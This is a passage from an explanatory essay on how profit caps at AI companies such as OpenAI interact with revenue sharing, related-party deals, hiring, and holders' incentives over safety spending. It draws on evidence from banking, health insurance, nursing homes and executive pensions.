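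These payments could have exceeded the capped return. The Information reported that under the earlier agreement OpenAI might have paid Microsoft as much as $135 billion through 2030. If that money was separate from the payout on its stake, Microsoft could have received it as a partner in addition to the full $92 billion as an investor.

In April 2026 the companies agreed to limit the payments. The limit is $38 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026), though the figure comes from a single unnamed person. At a rate of 20%, Microsoft will receive the full amount once OpenAI has made $190 billion in sales covered by the agreement, and will get no share of later sales. OpenAI capped Microsoft's share of its revenue a few months after removing the cap on Microsoft's stake. Reuters noted that the limit could make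 OpenAI more attractive to investors as it prepared for a stock-market listing, so safety doesn't seem to have been the reason for it.

A partner paid from sales also wants them to start early. In January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would begin charging for ChatGPT. Altman replied that OpenAI hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible, and asked whether Nadella had a preference. "Overall getting this in place sooner is best," Nadella answered, according to GeekWire. Two weeks later he asked how many subscribers OpenAI had added. The messages don't show which source of income he had in mind. Microsoft's capped stake was well below its limit, so he had a reason to want higher revenue even without a share of sales. Altman had his own reason to hurry, because OpenAI was turning away millions of users for lack of servers.

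Licences are harder still to limit. Since 2019 Microsoft has had the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products. When a business buys Copilot, Microsoft can keep the profit without OpenAI distributing anything to its holders. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI some of its revenue, but Quartz reports that it stopped under the April 2026 agreement. A better model from OpenAI can make Copilot more valuable, so Microsoft benefits from rapid progress even if its return as an investor is fixed.

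### Deals with a manager's other companies

People who run a startup can also profit when it does business with other companies they partly own. Such deals are called related-party transactions. Weiss cites reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing so, with several companies in which Altman had an interest. They included Helion, a company developing nuclear fusion power, which Altman then chaired, and the discussion site Reddit, in which he held a minority stake.

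Altman had no stake in OpenAI, but he could gain from its growth through his outside interests in Helion and Reddit. A fast-growing AI company needs more electricity, which Helion hopes to sell, and more text to train its models on, which Reddit has in abundance. This does not show that Altman favoured either company or pushed OpenAI to grow to benefit them.

The gain from such a deal can be much larger than the profit on the contract. Suppose a manager owns 10% of a young energy company that agrees to sell the startup $50 million of electricity a year at a 10% profit. The manager's share of the profit is only $500,000 a year. But if investors take the contract as a sign that the energy company has a future and value it at $1 billion more, the manager's stake rises by $100 million, even if the startup pays an ordinary price for its electricity.

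Investors can have similar interests. A venture fund that owns capped equity in an AI developer might also own uncapped equity in a dozen startups that build products with its models. If the developer releases a more powerful model, the startups may all benefit, and the fund could make more from them than from the developer.

### Why a fair price doesn't solve the problem

Related-party transactions are suspect in company law mainly because a manager might overcharge the company. If a startup pays $120 million for servers worth $100 million, the supplier has taken $20 million from the other holders. A fair price prevents this loss.

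But Weiss argues that even a deal at the market price, or one that favours the startup, can weaken a profit cap. The more money holders can make through other channels, the less they depend on the capped stake and the less the cap will influence them. A supplier that sells the startup servers at a 10% discount might still want a reckless launch, because it would make a fortune if the launch tripled its orders.

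However, income from outside the stake affects a decision only if it depends on that decision. Suppose an investor rents offices to the startup for a fixed $5 million a year. The rent is the same whether the startup launches its product now or spends another six months testing it, so it adds nothing to *B*. It may even make the investor more cautious, since a startup that collapses after a disaster will stop paying. By contrast, a cloud supplier that charges by the hour of use earns more as the product grows.

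The size of a deal is therefore a poor guide to how much it undermines a cap. A $1 billion contract for a fixed amount of computing might barely affect the supplier's view of a launch, while a revenue share worth $100 million might affect it considerably.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

A large company can get most of what makes an AI startup valuable without buying its shares. In a "reverse acquihire", it hires the startup's employees and pays a fee to license its technology. The startup uses the fee to repay its investors and continues to exist, often as a shell. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all made deals of this kind in 2024. Microsoft, already an investor in Inflection, reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence. The Character.AI fee was reportedly $2.7 billion.

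At a company with capped equity, such a deal could leave the nonprofit with nothing. Imagine a startup worth $1 billion. Its investors own 40% and can receive at most $200 million, while its staff own the other 60% and can receive at most $100 million. A buyer could pay $1 billion for the whole company, or it could pay a $200 million licence fee and offer the staff new contracts worth $500 million if they give up their stakes.

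| Who | Ordinary sale | Hiring and licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Investors receive | $200 million | $200 million |
| Staff receive | $100 million | $500 million |
| Nonprofit receives | $700 million | Nothing |
| Buyer pays | $1 billion | $700 million |

The investors do just as well as in an ordinary sale, the staff do much better, and the buyer saves $300 million. The caps still apply to the licence fee, because the investors receive it through their stakes. But the buyer has moved most of the startup's value into employment contracts, which the caps don't cover. A nonprofit that controls the board can refuse to grant the licence, but it can't stop the staff from leaving, and the technology may quickly lose its value without them.

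Weiss describes the structure of the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals as a bailout for struggling startups. The deals were not attempts to get round profit caps. A company with capped equity came closest to such a deal in November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman. GeekWire reported that over one weekend Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ him and his team.

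Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so hiring the staff would have given it both the technology and the people, as in a reverse acquihire. The employees would have exchanged capped stakes in OpenAI for pay from a company without a cap. Nadella testified that he did not want this, but that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join a competitor. Nobody has shown that the cap had anything to do with the plan, but the episode shows how quickly a large company can offer a startup's employees an alternative to capped equity.

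### Higher salaries and new grants

Weiss expects some employees to demand higher salaries in return for accepting a cap, which would leave the startup with less cash for research. An engineer whose cap costs her $2 million might accept an extra $500,000 a year for four years to make up for it.

This replaces the money without necessarily bringing back the temptation to release a dangerous product, because her salary is the same whether or not the company releases it, provided that the company survives. The nonprofit may receive less, because the company pays salaries before it distributes any profit, but the cap can still make her more careful. A bonus for meeting a release date or a sales target, however, rewards the behaviour that the cap was meant to discourage.

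A company can also keep granting new equity. If an engineer's first stake reaches its $5 million limit in her fourth year, a second stake with its own $5 million limit gives her a reason again to want the company to become more valuable. A lifetime limit on all her grants would prevent this, but the company would then have one fewer way to keep her.

Secondary sales create a similar gap if a new owner gets a new cap. For example, an employee's stake might be worth $20 million without a cap but be able to pay out only $5 million. If the $5 million limit stays with the stake, no sensible buyer will pay more than that. If the contract instead lets the buyer earn ten times the purchase price, the buyer might pay the employee close to $20 million.

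### Limits on pay and profit in other industries

No study has measured how often holders get around profit caps in AI companies, because there have been so few such caps. But governments have limited pay and profit in other industries, and economists have studied how firms responded.

From 2014 the European Union limited bankers' bonuses to 100% of their fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders approved. Regulators hoped smaller bonuses would discourage the kind of risk-taking that had contributed to the financial crisis. *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023) compares executives and banks according to how strongly the rule affected them. Banks made up for the lost bonuses by raising fixed pay. More executives left on average, mainly because of departures by chief executives at banks that were already performing badly. The researchers found no reduction in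 the risks banks took, although they call this evidence only suggestive.

Banks could easily satisfy the European rule without cutting anyone's pay, because raising a banker's salary also raised the permitted bonus. A banker with a salary of €500,000 and a bonus of €1.5 million could move to a salary of €1 million and a bonus of €1 million, and still earn €2 million. A cap on equity is a fixed sum, so a higher salary does not raise it. A young startup also has less cash than a bank to pay its staff, though this is hardly true of the largest AI companies.

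The result still does not fit well with the theory behind profit caps. Shifting pay from bonuses to salaries narrows the gap between an executive's pay in good and bad years, and a narrower gap reduced cheating in the online experiment by Necker and Le Maux, but banks do not seem to have become safer. One possible reason is that a high salary protects executives when a gamble fails. Another is that a bank's risk depends on many decisions besides those of its top executives, so a change in their behaviour might be hard to detect.

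American health insurers faced a limit on profit margins rather than pay. From 2011, the Affordable Care Act required them to spend at least 80% of premiums on medical care and improving its quality in the individual and small-employer markets, and 85% in the large-employer market. Insurers that spent less had to refund the difference to customers. In *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (2019), Cicala, Lieber and Marone compared insurers that had been below the required level before the law with those that had already met it. Premiums did not change at the insurers that had been below it, but their medical costs rose by about 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market, almost exactly as much as they needed to reach the threshold.

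Suppose an insurer collects $1,000 from a customer and spends $700 on care. Under the 80% rule it must refund $100, so it keeps $200 for administration and profit. If its spending on care rises to $800, it owes no refund and still keeps $200. The insurer has no reason to bargain hard with hospitals over that last $100. The law still reduces its margin, but the $100 goes to healthcare providers instead of the customer.

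Holders above a profit cap are in a similar position, because any extra profit goes to the nonprofit. They lose nothing if the company pays too much for its servers or moves into a lavish office, and they may gain if they own the supplier or work in the office. But an insurer may keep more dollars if it collects more in premiums and spends more on care, because its limit is a percentage. Capped holders can't raise their limit the same way, because a cap on equity applies to the total return on a stake.

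Nursing homes are the clearest example of profits moving through related companies. Many owners split the business so that one company runs the home while others own the building or provide management services. Gandhi and Olenski (2024), in *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care*, used financial records from Illinois to study how a home's costs changed when it began doing business with a company under the same ownership. They found that homes paid these companies inflated rents and management fees. Applying the same markups to all such deals, they estimated that 63% of nursing home profits in 2019 were hidden in payments to related companies.

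Suppose a home would have made $1 million, but its owner, who is also its landlord, raises the rent by $630,000. The home's accounts then show a profit of only $370,000, though the owner still receives the full $1 million. A formula that sends "profit above the cap" to a nonprofit would apply only to the $370,000, because the extra rent is deducted first.

These owners were not avoiding a profit cap. Homes that look poor may have a stronger case for higher government payments and fewer assets to lose if a patient's family sues. The owners also controlled both sides of each deal and could choose the price, whereas an outside investor with a minority stake in an AI startup has to persuade other people to sign the contract. But it's easier to compare rents for similar buildings than to judge a fair price for a unique licence or a $250 billion computing contract.

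### How a company could close the gaps

The most direct response is to count everything a holder earns from the company towards the cap. If *D* is the profit from other deals, the company would pay the holder no more than *C* − *D* on the stake. An investor with a $100 million cap who had already made $30 million selling it servers could receive at most another $70 million. Once the sales profit and the payout from the stake together reached $100 million, each extra dollar of sales profit would reduce the payout by a dollar, leaving the investor's total unchanged.

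The contract would have to count the supplier's profit, not its revenue. If it counted revenue, a supplier that spends $80 to provide $100 of computing would lose $100 from its stake to earn $20 of profit, and would stop selling. But profit is hard to measure when the same data centres serve thousands of customers, and the supplier knows far more about its costs than the startup does. The rule would also fail if a supplier had already earned more than *C* from its sales. The startup could withhold the entire payout from the stake, but the supplier would still have more than *C* unless the contract made it pay some back.

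Some benefits could not be counted toward a cap. It would be very difficult to work out how much of Copilot's profit comes from OpenAI's models, or what Microsoft gained by learning to build better data centres. A contract could not easily count the rise in Altman's Reddit shares either, since other investors decide what those are worth. An engineer who leaves for a better-paid job owes her former employer none of the extra pay.

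A startup could instead require people with no financial interest to approve related-party transactions. When OpenAI announced its partnership with Reddit in May 2024, it said its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. A review like this can catch inflated prices and unnecessary purchases, so it is a good defence against what happened in nursing homes.

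Approving individual deals does much less about Weiss's concern. If directors ask only whether the price is fair, they will approve a fairly priced deal that gives the holder a reason to want more sales for as long as the contract lasts. They would also need to ask how the holder's income depends on the startup's decisions. They could insist on a fixed fee instead of a share of revenue, or keep the holder out of decisions about releases. But a company with one possible supplier may have to accept that supplier's terms. Approving deals also can't stop a rival from hiring the startup's staff.

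Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Microsoft now reports its revenue from OpenAI because accounting rules treat the two as related parties, so outsiders can see that the business relationship is worth billions of dollars a quarter. But the $24.1 billion it recorded in the year to June 2026 combines revenue sharing with other commercial income and doesn't show profit, so it gives only a rough idea of how much Microsoft would gain from any particular launch. Managers' private investments may not appear in public accounts.

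Good information has an effect only if someone can act on it. American nursing homes have to report payments to related companies, and Gandhi and Olenski used these records to estimate the hidden profits. Having to disclose the deals had not stopped the owners from profiting from them.

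## Can a cap make holders oppose safety spending?

In the examples so far, holders have mostly had to give up money to protect the public. But accidents are expensive, so a safer product can also make a company more valuable. A profit cap can then have the opposite of its intended effect, because a holder whose stake is near the limit gains little if the safety work raises the company's value but still bears a share of the loss if it doesn't.

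### When safety is good business

An unsafe AI product can bring a company bad publicity, lawsuits and closer attention from regulators. Weiss cites a complaint against the American health insurer UnitedHealthcare alleging that an AI model ended elderly patients' coverage too early. He also cites a 2024 lawsuit in which eight daily newspapers accused OpenAI and Microsoft of illegally using news articles to power their chatbots. A large technology company can usually survive such trouble, but a startup with little cash may lose the customers, investors and engineers it depends on.

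In his short version for ECGI, Weiss argues that an owner who wants only profit supports safety measures mainly because the owner expects them to raise the value of the stake. A cap that removes the reward for reckless growth can also remove this financial reward for safety.

### Romeo and Juliette

Weiss illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI startup, Alpha, which its owners expect to sell for $100 million. Romeo and Juliette each own half, but only Romeo's payout has a cap, with any excess going to a nonprofit. Alpha's managers care about safety and have no personal interest in the outcome, but Romeo and Juliette can each veto any decision about it.

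The managers propose a safety feature that would benefit the public. It has a 50% chance of raising Alpha's sale price to $120 million, for example by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering the price to $90 million because it prevents too few lawsuits to cover its cost. The average is $105 million, so the feature is a good investment.

Juliette's half will be worth either $60 million or $45 million, an average of $52.5 million. She expects to gain $2.5 million and supports the feature even if she cares nothing about the public. Romeo's answer depends on his cap:

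| Romeo's cap | Payout if the feature fails | Payout if it succeeds | Average | Change from no feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | $47.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $45 million | $60 million | $52.5 million | +$2.5 million |

With a $500 million cap, Romeo is in the same position as Juliette. With a $5 million cap, he gets $5 million whatever happens, so even slight concern for the public is enough to win his support. The $50 million cap is the problem. His half of Alpha is already worth $50 million, so he can't gain from success, but failure would cost him $5 million.

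With these numbers, Romeo expects to lose money only if his cap is between $45 million and $55 million. If the cap is lower, he reaches it even if the feature fails, and if it is higher, he keeps enough of the gain from success to make up for the risk of failure. The expected loss is also fairly small, at most $2.5 million, so Romeo will still support the feature if he would give up more than that for the public benefit. The holder in the product-launch example, who would pay up to $20 million to avoid harm, would readily support the feature for a similar benefit. A cap is most likely to block safety work when the holder puts little value on the public benefit and has a stake worth very close to the cap.

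Romeo also needs the power to block it, through a veto or a credible threat to leave or withhold money.

### What if nobody knows what Alpha is worth?

The $100 million in Weiss's example is an average of many possible sale prices. He calculates Romeo's payout as if Alpha were certain to sell for exactly that amount, but a startup's sale price is rarely so predictable.

Suppose instead that, without the feature, Alpha is equally likely to sell for $50 million, $100 million or $150 million, so the average price is still $100 million. The feature still has an even chance of adding $20 million or subtracting $10 million, and Romeo still has a $50 million cap.

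If Alpha would otherwise sell for $50 million, Romeo's half is far below the cap, and he expects to gain $2.5 million from the feature, just as Juliette does. If it would sell for $100 million, he expects to lose $2.5 million. If it would sell for $150 million, he reaches the cap with or without the feature. The expected gain and loss cancel out, so Romeo has no financial reason to oppose the feature. If the $100 million price were less likely than the other two, he would expect to gain from the feature, though less than Juliette.

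The problem is therefore worst when holders can predict the company's value and that value is near the point where the cap applies. This could happen shortly before a sale, once buyers have named their prices. The problem is less severe for a young startup that might be worth nothing or $10 billion.

The source of the uncertainty also matters. Suppose Alpha has a 90% chance of selling for $110 million and a 10% chance of facing a lawsuit that leaves it worth $10 million. The average is again $100 million. A different safety feature would cost $5 million and prevent the lawsuit, making Alpha worth $105 million for certain.

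Juliette still expects to gain $2.5 million, but Romeo, with the same $50 million cap, now expects to gain $4.5 million. Without the feature, he has a 90% chance of $50 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, an average of $45.5 million. With it, he is sure of $50 million. The feature reduces his half from $55 million to $52.5 million when there is no lawsuit, but the difference comes out of the nonprofit's share.

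This feature works like insurance, while the one in Weiss's example is a bet. A holder near the cap has little reason to bet but good reason to buy insurance, because he has a lot to lose and someone else pays part of the premium. Much ordinary safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous behaviour or protecting it from theft, seems closer to insurance, so Weiss's example may make caps look worse than they are.

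### A reckless launch

A cap can also stop a dangerous gamble. Suppose Alpha could release a powerful product without proper testing. There is a 20% chance that the product succeeds and makes Alpha worth $400 million, and an 80% chance that it goes badly wrong and leaves the company worth $40 million.

On average, Alpha would be worth $112 million, so Juliette expects to gain $6 million. If money is all she cares about, she supports the launch. Romeo, with his $50 million cap, has a 20% chance of getting $50 million and an 80% chance of getting $20 million. His average is $26 million, which is $24 million less than he has now, so he refuses even if money is all he cares about.

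The same cap therefore makes Romeo oppose both the safety feature and the reckless launch. A different cap would do better:

| Romeo's cap | Expected change from the safety feature | Expected change from the reckless launch |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | None | None |
| $50 million | −$2.5 million | −$24 million |
| $100 million | +$2.5 million | −$14 million |
| $500 million | +$2.5 million | +$6 million |

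With a $100 million cap, twice what his half is worth today, Romeo supports the safety feature and rejects the launch. Any cap between $20 million and $170 million would make him reject the launch, while only caps between $45 million and $55 million would make him oppose the feature. The launch has a much wider range of outcomes, so a cap well above the current value of his stake can still remove most of what he would gain if the launch succeeded.

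But these results depend on the safety feature being a small bet and the launch a large one, and safety work can be a large bet too. Alpha might spend years designing a new kind of AI system that is easier to control, without knowing whether customers will want it. If that project had a 20% chance of making the company worth $400 million and an 80% chance of leaving it worth $40 million, Romeo would face the same figures as in the reckless launch, and he would refuse again. Weiss has such long-term projects in mind when he argues that capped holders will be reluctant to give up value today for a possible gain later.

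Some dangerous products carry almost no financial risk. A voice-cloning tool that helps criminals defraud elderly people might bring in steady subscriptions for years, and the victims may never manage to sue. A holder below the cap gains from those subscriptions like any other owner, and the risk of financial loss gives them no reason to object. A cap discourages financial gambles near and above the limit, including some that may be safe for the public, but it may not discourage a dangerous product that earns steady profits.

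### Capped holders and lenders

Economists have studied a similar conflict between a company's owners and its lenders. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) consider a company that owes its lenders a fixed sum. The lenders receive that sum or the value of the whole company, whichever is less. This is the same formula as a profit cap, min(*S*, *C*), with the debt in place of the cap *C* and the value of the whole company in place of the holder's share *S*.

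Owners of an indebted company keep whatever is left after the debt is repaid, which gives them a reason to gamble. Jensen and Meckling observe that nobody would lend $100 million to an entrepreneur who had put in only $10,000, because the entrepreneur would keep most of the gain if a long shot succeeded and the lenders would bear most of the loss if it failed.

The owners may even prefer a gamble that lowers the company's average value. Suppose a company owes $50 million and can choose between a project certain to bring in $60 million and one with an even chance of bringing in $110 million or nothing. The safe project leaves the owners $10 million after the company repays the debt. The risky one brings in only $55 million on average, but it gives the owners a 50% chance of $60 million, so their average rises to $30 million. The lenders' average falls from $50 million to $25 million.

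In a capped company, holders near their limits are like the lenders, and the nonprofit that receives the excess is like the owners. With a $50 million cap, Romeo expects to lose $24 million from the reckless launch. The nonprofit, which would otherwise get nothing, has a 20% chance of $150 million. Its expected gain is $30 million, five times Juliette's. If the nonprofit controls the board, as OpenAI's did, the organisation responsible for protecting the public has the largest expected gain from the gamble.

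The nonprofit could also offer Romeo some of its gain to withdraw his veto. If it promised him $25 million, he would be $1 million better off on average than without the launch, and the nonprofit would still expect to gain $5 million. A similar deal could persuade him to accept the safety feature, which would bring the nonprofit an average of $5 million and cost him $2.5 million. A cap's effect on a veto therefore depends partly on whether the company's rules let holders and the nonprofit pay each other to drop their objections.

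Weiss notes that one traditional argument for running companies in the interests of shareholders is that people with fixed claims, such as lenders, are cautious and would turn down too many good risks. He expects capped holders to be cautious for the same reason, but the comparison fits some of them much better than others. A lender to a healthy company expects full repayment and can gain almost nothing from further success. An employee at a new startup may have a stake worth a hundredth of the cap, and will want growth as much as any uncapped colleague does. The same employee might start to think like a lender years later, as the stake approaches the cap.

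A cap doesn't make everyone more cautious. Stephen Ross's *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004) shows that no pay formula makes every possible person bolder, or every possible person more cautious, though many people had assumed that stock options would always make managers bolder. A formula changes the shape of the gamble, but it also changes how rich people will be in each outcome and how much money they have at risk. Some people take more risks when they are richer, and others take fewer.

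A cap can also make a holder careless with money above the limit. Suppose Romeo's half of Alpha is worth $100 million and his cap is $50 million. A project has an even chance of changing that value to $60 million or $120 million. Juliette would refuse because the average is $90 million, less than the half is worth now. Romeo receives $50 million either way, so he might agree just because the project sounds interesting.

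### What happens when executives hold debt

Few companies have capped their holders' profits, but many have paid their chief executives partly in pensions and deferred salary. Economists call these "inside debt" because the company owes the money to someone who works there. The debt is often unsecured, so an executive may lose much of it if the company fails, and gains little from it if the company does very well. If people with fixed claims neglect safety, companies whose chief executives hold a lot of inside debt should behave worse.

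Companies seem to behave slightly better when their chief executives hold more inside debt, or debt-like pay. In *Does CEO debt-like compensation mitigate corporate social irresponsibility?*, Chen, He and Krishnan (2023) studied 462 American companies between 2008 and 2015, using an index of media reports about environmental damage, mistreatment of workers and other misconduct. Companies whose chief executives held more inside debt in one year had lower scores the next.

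Chen and colleagues suggest that scandals drive away lenders and business partners, which makes the company more likely to fail and leave the executive's pension unpaid. The link was stronger at companies with poor credit ratings or difficulty raising money, which fits that explanation. It was also stronger for younger and newer chief executives. But it appeared only among companies with more inside debt than the median, and it did not extend to failures of corporate governance.

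This is the insurance effect from the lawsuit example. Chen and colleagues did not expect inside debt (pensions and deferred pay) to encourage good works in general, since an executive with a pension has a reason to prevent disasters but not necessarily to improve the company's prospects. But *CEO inside debt holdings and CSR activities* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2020) found that American companies whose chief executives had large amounts of inside debt also did more in the name of social responsibility. The link was weaker when the executive held many stock options, and stronger in controversial industries, where a good reputation may be a useful defence.

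Neither study proves that the form of pay caused the behaviour. Old, stable companies are more likely to offer generous pensions, and they may have fewer scandals for other reasons. Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for each company's size, age, finances and previous incidents. They also found no such link between misconduct and the inside debt of less senior executives. Still, a cautious board might choose both a cautious chief executive and a large pension.

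In 2005 a new American accounting standard made stock options less attractive to companies by requiring them to count share-based pay as an expense. Monika Tarsalewska, a researcher who studied the effects, told HR Grapevine (2025) that workplace violations fell as chief executives received fewer options. Options are roughly the opposite of capped equity, because their payoff has no upper limit. Companies did not choose the accounting rule, so their attitudes to safety can't explain its introduction, but other influences on workplace safety may have changed around the same time.

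But caution can also reduce research spending. Choy, Lin and Officer (2014), in *Does freezing a defined benefit pension plan affect firm risk?*, studied companies that froze their traditional pension plans, so that staff stopped building up new benefits. Afterwards these companies borrowed more, their credit ratings fell, and they shifted spending from buildings and equipment to research and development. The result suggests that managers with pensions at risk had been avoiding research because its rewards are uncertain. Cassell and colleagues (2012), as summarised by Chen and colleagues, also found that companies spent less on research when their chief executives held more inside debt.

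This supports Weiss's concern about ambitious safety projects. An AI company's managers can be confident that a better security system will prevent some thefts, but research into controlling future AI systems may produce nothing useful for years. None of these studies separates safety research from other research, so it isn't clear whether executives with inside debt cut both equally.

Executives can also have pensions that barely resemble debt. Anantharaman, Fang and Gong (2014), in *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts*, point out that plans for ordinary staff are at least partly secured, and that some executives can invest deferred pay in shares or withdraw it before they retire. These arrangements may weaken or eliminate the incentive to be careful. Almost all of this evidence comes from established companies, whose chief executives have a realistic chance of collecting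 their full pensions, so it is a better guide to a successful AI company near its caps than to a startup in its first year.

### A very low cap

One way to avoid the problem is to set the cap so low that holders reach it in almost every outcome. With a $5 million cap, Romeo has no financial reason to oppose the safety feature or support the reckless launch, so his concern for the public decides both questions. He would still worry about a project with a 10% chance of destroying Alpha, because it would cost him an average of $500,000.

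But when a decision doesn't affect a holder's payout, small side interests can sway him. If Romeo's consulting firm would earn $100,000 from the reckless launch, that might be enough to win his support. He also has little reason to notice bad management, because Alpha could lose $90 million of its $100 million value without reducing his payout. A company with a very low cap needs someone else to monitor its spending, and it has to find holders who care about the public.

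### A gradual limit

A company could also let holders keep part of the excess. The Windfall Clause, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2020), applies a similar idea to whole companies. An AI developer would promise to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. The share it gave away would rise in brackets, as income tax does, so the company would always keep part of each extra dollar.

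Suppose Romeo keeps everything up to $50 million and 60% of anything above it. He receives $56 million if the safety feature succeeds and $45 million if it fails. The average is $50.5 million, so he now has a small financial reason to support the feature. He still opposes the reckless launch, which has a 20% chance of bringing him $140 million and an 80% chance of bringing him $20 million. His average from the launch is $44 million, a loss of $6 million.

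The gradual limit works in this case because Romeo keeps more than half of the excess. The feature can raise the value of his share by $10 million or lower it by $5 million, so he needs to keep at least half of the gain to balance the loss. He would have to keep more to support less promising safety work. A steep drop in the rate between two brackets can also bring the problem back. If Romeo kept 60% of each dollar up to $100 million but only 20% above that, he would oppose the same feature once his half of Alpha was worth $100 million, because he could gain $2 million or lose $3 million.

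In *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?*, Dittmann, Yu and Zhang (2017) model which chief executive contract is best for shareholders. That contract protects the executive from losses when results are bad. As results improve, pay rises at an increasing rate while they are middling and at a decreasing rate once they are good. The model explained the real contracts of 1,707 chief executives much better than a model that ignored risk-taking. But the public may want executives to take fewer risks than shareholders do.

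A gradual limit also brings back some of the temptation that a cap is meant to remove. In the earlier product-launch example, a $60 million cap reduced the holder's gain from the launch to $10 million, less than the $20 million they would give up to prevent the harm. If the holder also kept 60% of the excess, the gain would rise to $22 million, and they would support the launch. If they kept 40%, the gain would be $18 million, and they would still oppose the launch. A share large enough to make holders welcome safety improvements may also be large enough to make them accept a harmful but profitable product.

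### Paying for safety directly

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests giving staff extra shares for meeting safety goals. Those shares would be useless to someone who has already reached a cap. If Romeo's stake is worth $75 million and he can receive only $50 million, doubling his shares would not increase his payout.

A capped company would have to pay a cash bonus or raise the cap. For instance, Alpha could raise Romeo's limit from $50 million to $60 million if the safety feature passed an independent test. If the feature passed whenever it succeeded commercially, he would receive either $60 million or $45 million, an average gain of $2.5 million, the same as Juliette's.

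Romeo would then have a strong interest in the result of the test. If the company rewarded holders for a low number of reported accidents, they could earn the reward by discouraging reports. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, warns that whoever measures safety would have great influence over pay. Boards normally set executives' pay, but the chapter argues that a board might lose its commitment to safety and manipulate the measurements. It suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

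A company can reduce bonuses for failures that are easy to judge and may come to light within months, such as a model that discriminates against certain job applicants or a copyright infringement. For dangers that might not appear for decades, it could reward only the precautions people take now, and experts may disagree about which ones work.

### Debt tied to the mission

The same chapter discusses two unusual kinds of debt. The first, "flexible low yield paper", is a cheap loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the company's social mission. The conversion would shrink the other owners' stakes, which gives them a reason to keep to the mission.

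Suppose Alpha is worth $100 million and has borrowed $20 million. If it keeps its mission, it repays the loan, and Romeo and Juliette share the remaining $80 million. If it abandons the mission, the lender gets 30% of the shares instead of repayment. If abandoning the mission raised Alpha's value to $110 million, Romeo and Juliette would be left with $77 million, so they would keep the mission. If it raised Alpha's value to $150 million, they would be left with $105 million, so they would abandon it despite the loan.

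The loan puts no financial pressure on a capped holder whose stake is worth far more than the cap. If Alpha were worth $400 million, losing 30% of the company to the lender would reduce Romeo's half from $190 million to $140 million. With a $50 million cap, he would receive $50 million either way, and Juliette and the nonprofit would bear the whole loss.

The second kind, a "corporate social responsibility bond", is a loan that the company doesn't have to repay if it meets agreed social goals. This could solve Romeo's original problem. Suppose Alpha owes $10 million on such a loan and would be worth $100 million after repaying it. If Alpha builds the safety feature, the lender will cancel the debt, and the company will be worth $130 million if the feature succeeds and $100 million if it fails. With his $50 million cap, Romeo receives $50 million in both cases, so he no longer loses anything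 by agreeing to the feature.

The bond works by covering the loss from failure, which a holder at the cap still cares about. A reward for success would mostly go to Juliette and the nonprofit. But the lender has to accept losing $10 million whenever the company behaves well, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* expresses doubt that startups could find many investors willing to do that.

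## Can a company raise money, hire and keep its cap?

A company that caps returns offers investors and engineers less than the usual reward for the usual risks of a startup. They can go elsewhere, so the company may have to compensate them in other ways or give up the cap.

### The price of capital

The venture fund in the first section turned $20 million into $54 million because one of its twenty investments returned $50 million. If all twenty companies had capped returns at ten times the investment, the winner would have paid $10 million, and the fund would have got back $14 million of its $20 million. The fund would have needed a cap of at least 16 times to break even.

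Fund managers also look for investments that could "return the fund", meaning that one success pays back everything the fund has invested. If a $20 million fund puts $1 million into a startup, the cap must be at least 20 times the investment for that to be possible. Weiss thinks some investors will turn down a capped startup for this reason.

Others might still invest if they got a larger share. Suppose a startup has a 5% chance of being worth $4 billion and a 20% chance of being worth $200 million, and otherwise fails. An investor will put in $10 million if the average payout is $24 million, enough to make up for the risk and the long wait.

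| Cap | Share of the startup the investor needs |
|---|---|
| None, or 40 times and above | 10% |
| 30 times | 22.5% |
| 20 times | 35% |
| 10 times | 47.5% |

The cap reduces what the investor earns in the best outcome, and only a larger share of a modest success can make up for that. This leaves the founders with much less if the company does only modestly well. The investor may also gain influence, since a larger share usually carries more votes.

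The larger share also gives the investor a stronger incentive to raise the startup's value until the cap is reached. Suppose the startup could raise its value from $150 million to $160 million by selling its users' personal data. An uncapped investor with 10% would gain $1 million, while one with 47.5% and a ten-times cap would gain $4.75 million. The capped investor has less reason to favor a reckless attempt to reach $4 billion, but much more reason to favor steady profits until the startup is worth about $211 million, when the stake reaches its cap.

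A cap may also change who invests. Venture funds, which care most about the return, have the most reason to leave. A large technology company that invests to get access to the startup's models loses less from a cap. The cap could therefore drive away the investors whose behavior it would have influenced, leaving the startup dependent on the others.

Even investors who could accept a cap may not take the time to understand it. Weiss notes that venture capitalists meet dozens of startups for each one they fund, and that about 85% of startup charters filed in 2022 followed a standard industry model. He warns that a startup with an unusual legal form may lose out to one whose documents look familiar. Few AI startups take that risk. Idris, in *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*, found that only four of 96 American generative AI startups were nonprofits or benefit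 corporations, and a benefit corporation doesn't limit returns.

### Hiring against uncapped rivals

Suppose two AI companies offer an engineer the same salary and a stake with a 2% chance of being worth $50 million, but one company caps the stake at $10 million. The uncapped stake is worth $1 million on average and the capped one $200,000, so the company with the cap would have to pay her an extra $200,000 a year for four years to make up the difference. Doing this for 500 such engineers would cost $100 million a year. They might accept less, because $10 million would already change their lives.

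Competition makes it even harder to hire under a cap. When OpenAI capped its employees' stakes in 2019, few other startups were trying to build AGI. By 2025, an engineer who wanted to do similar work could get uncapped equity at Anthropic or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

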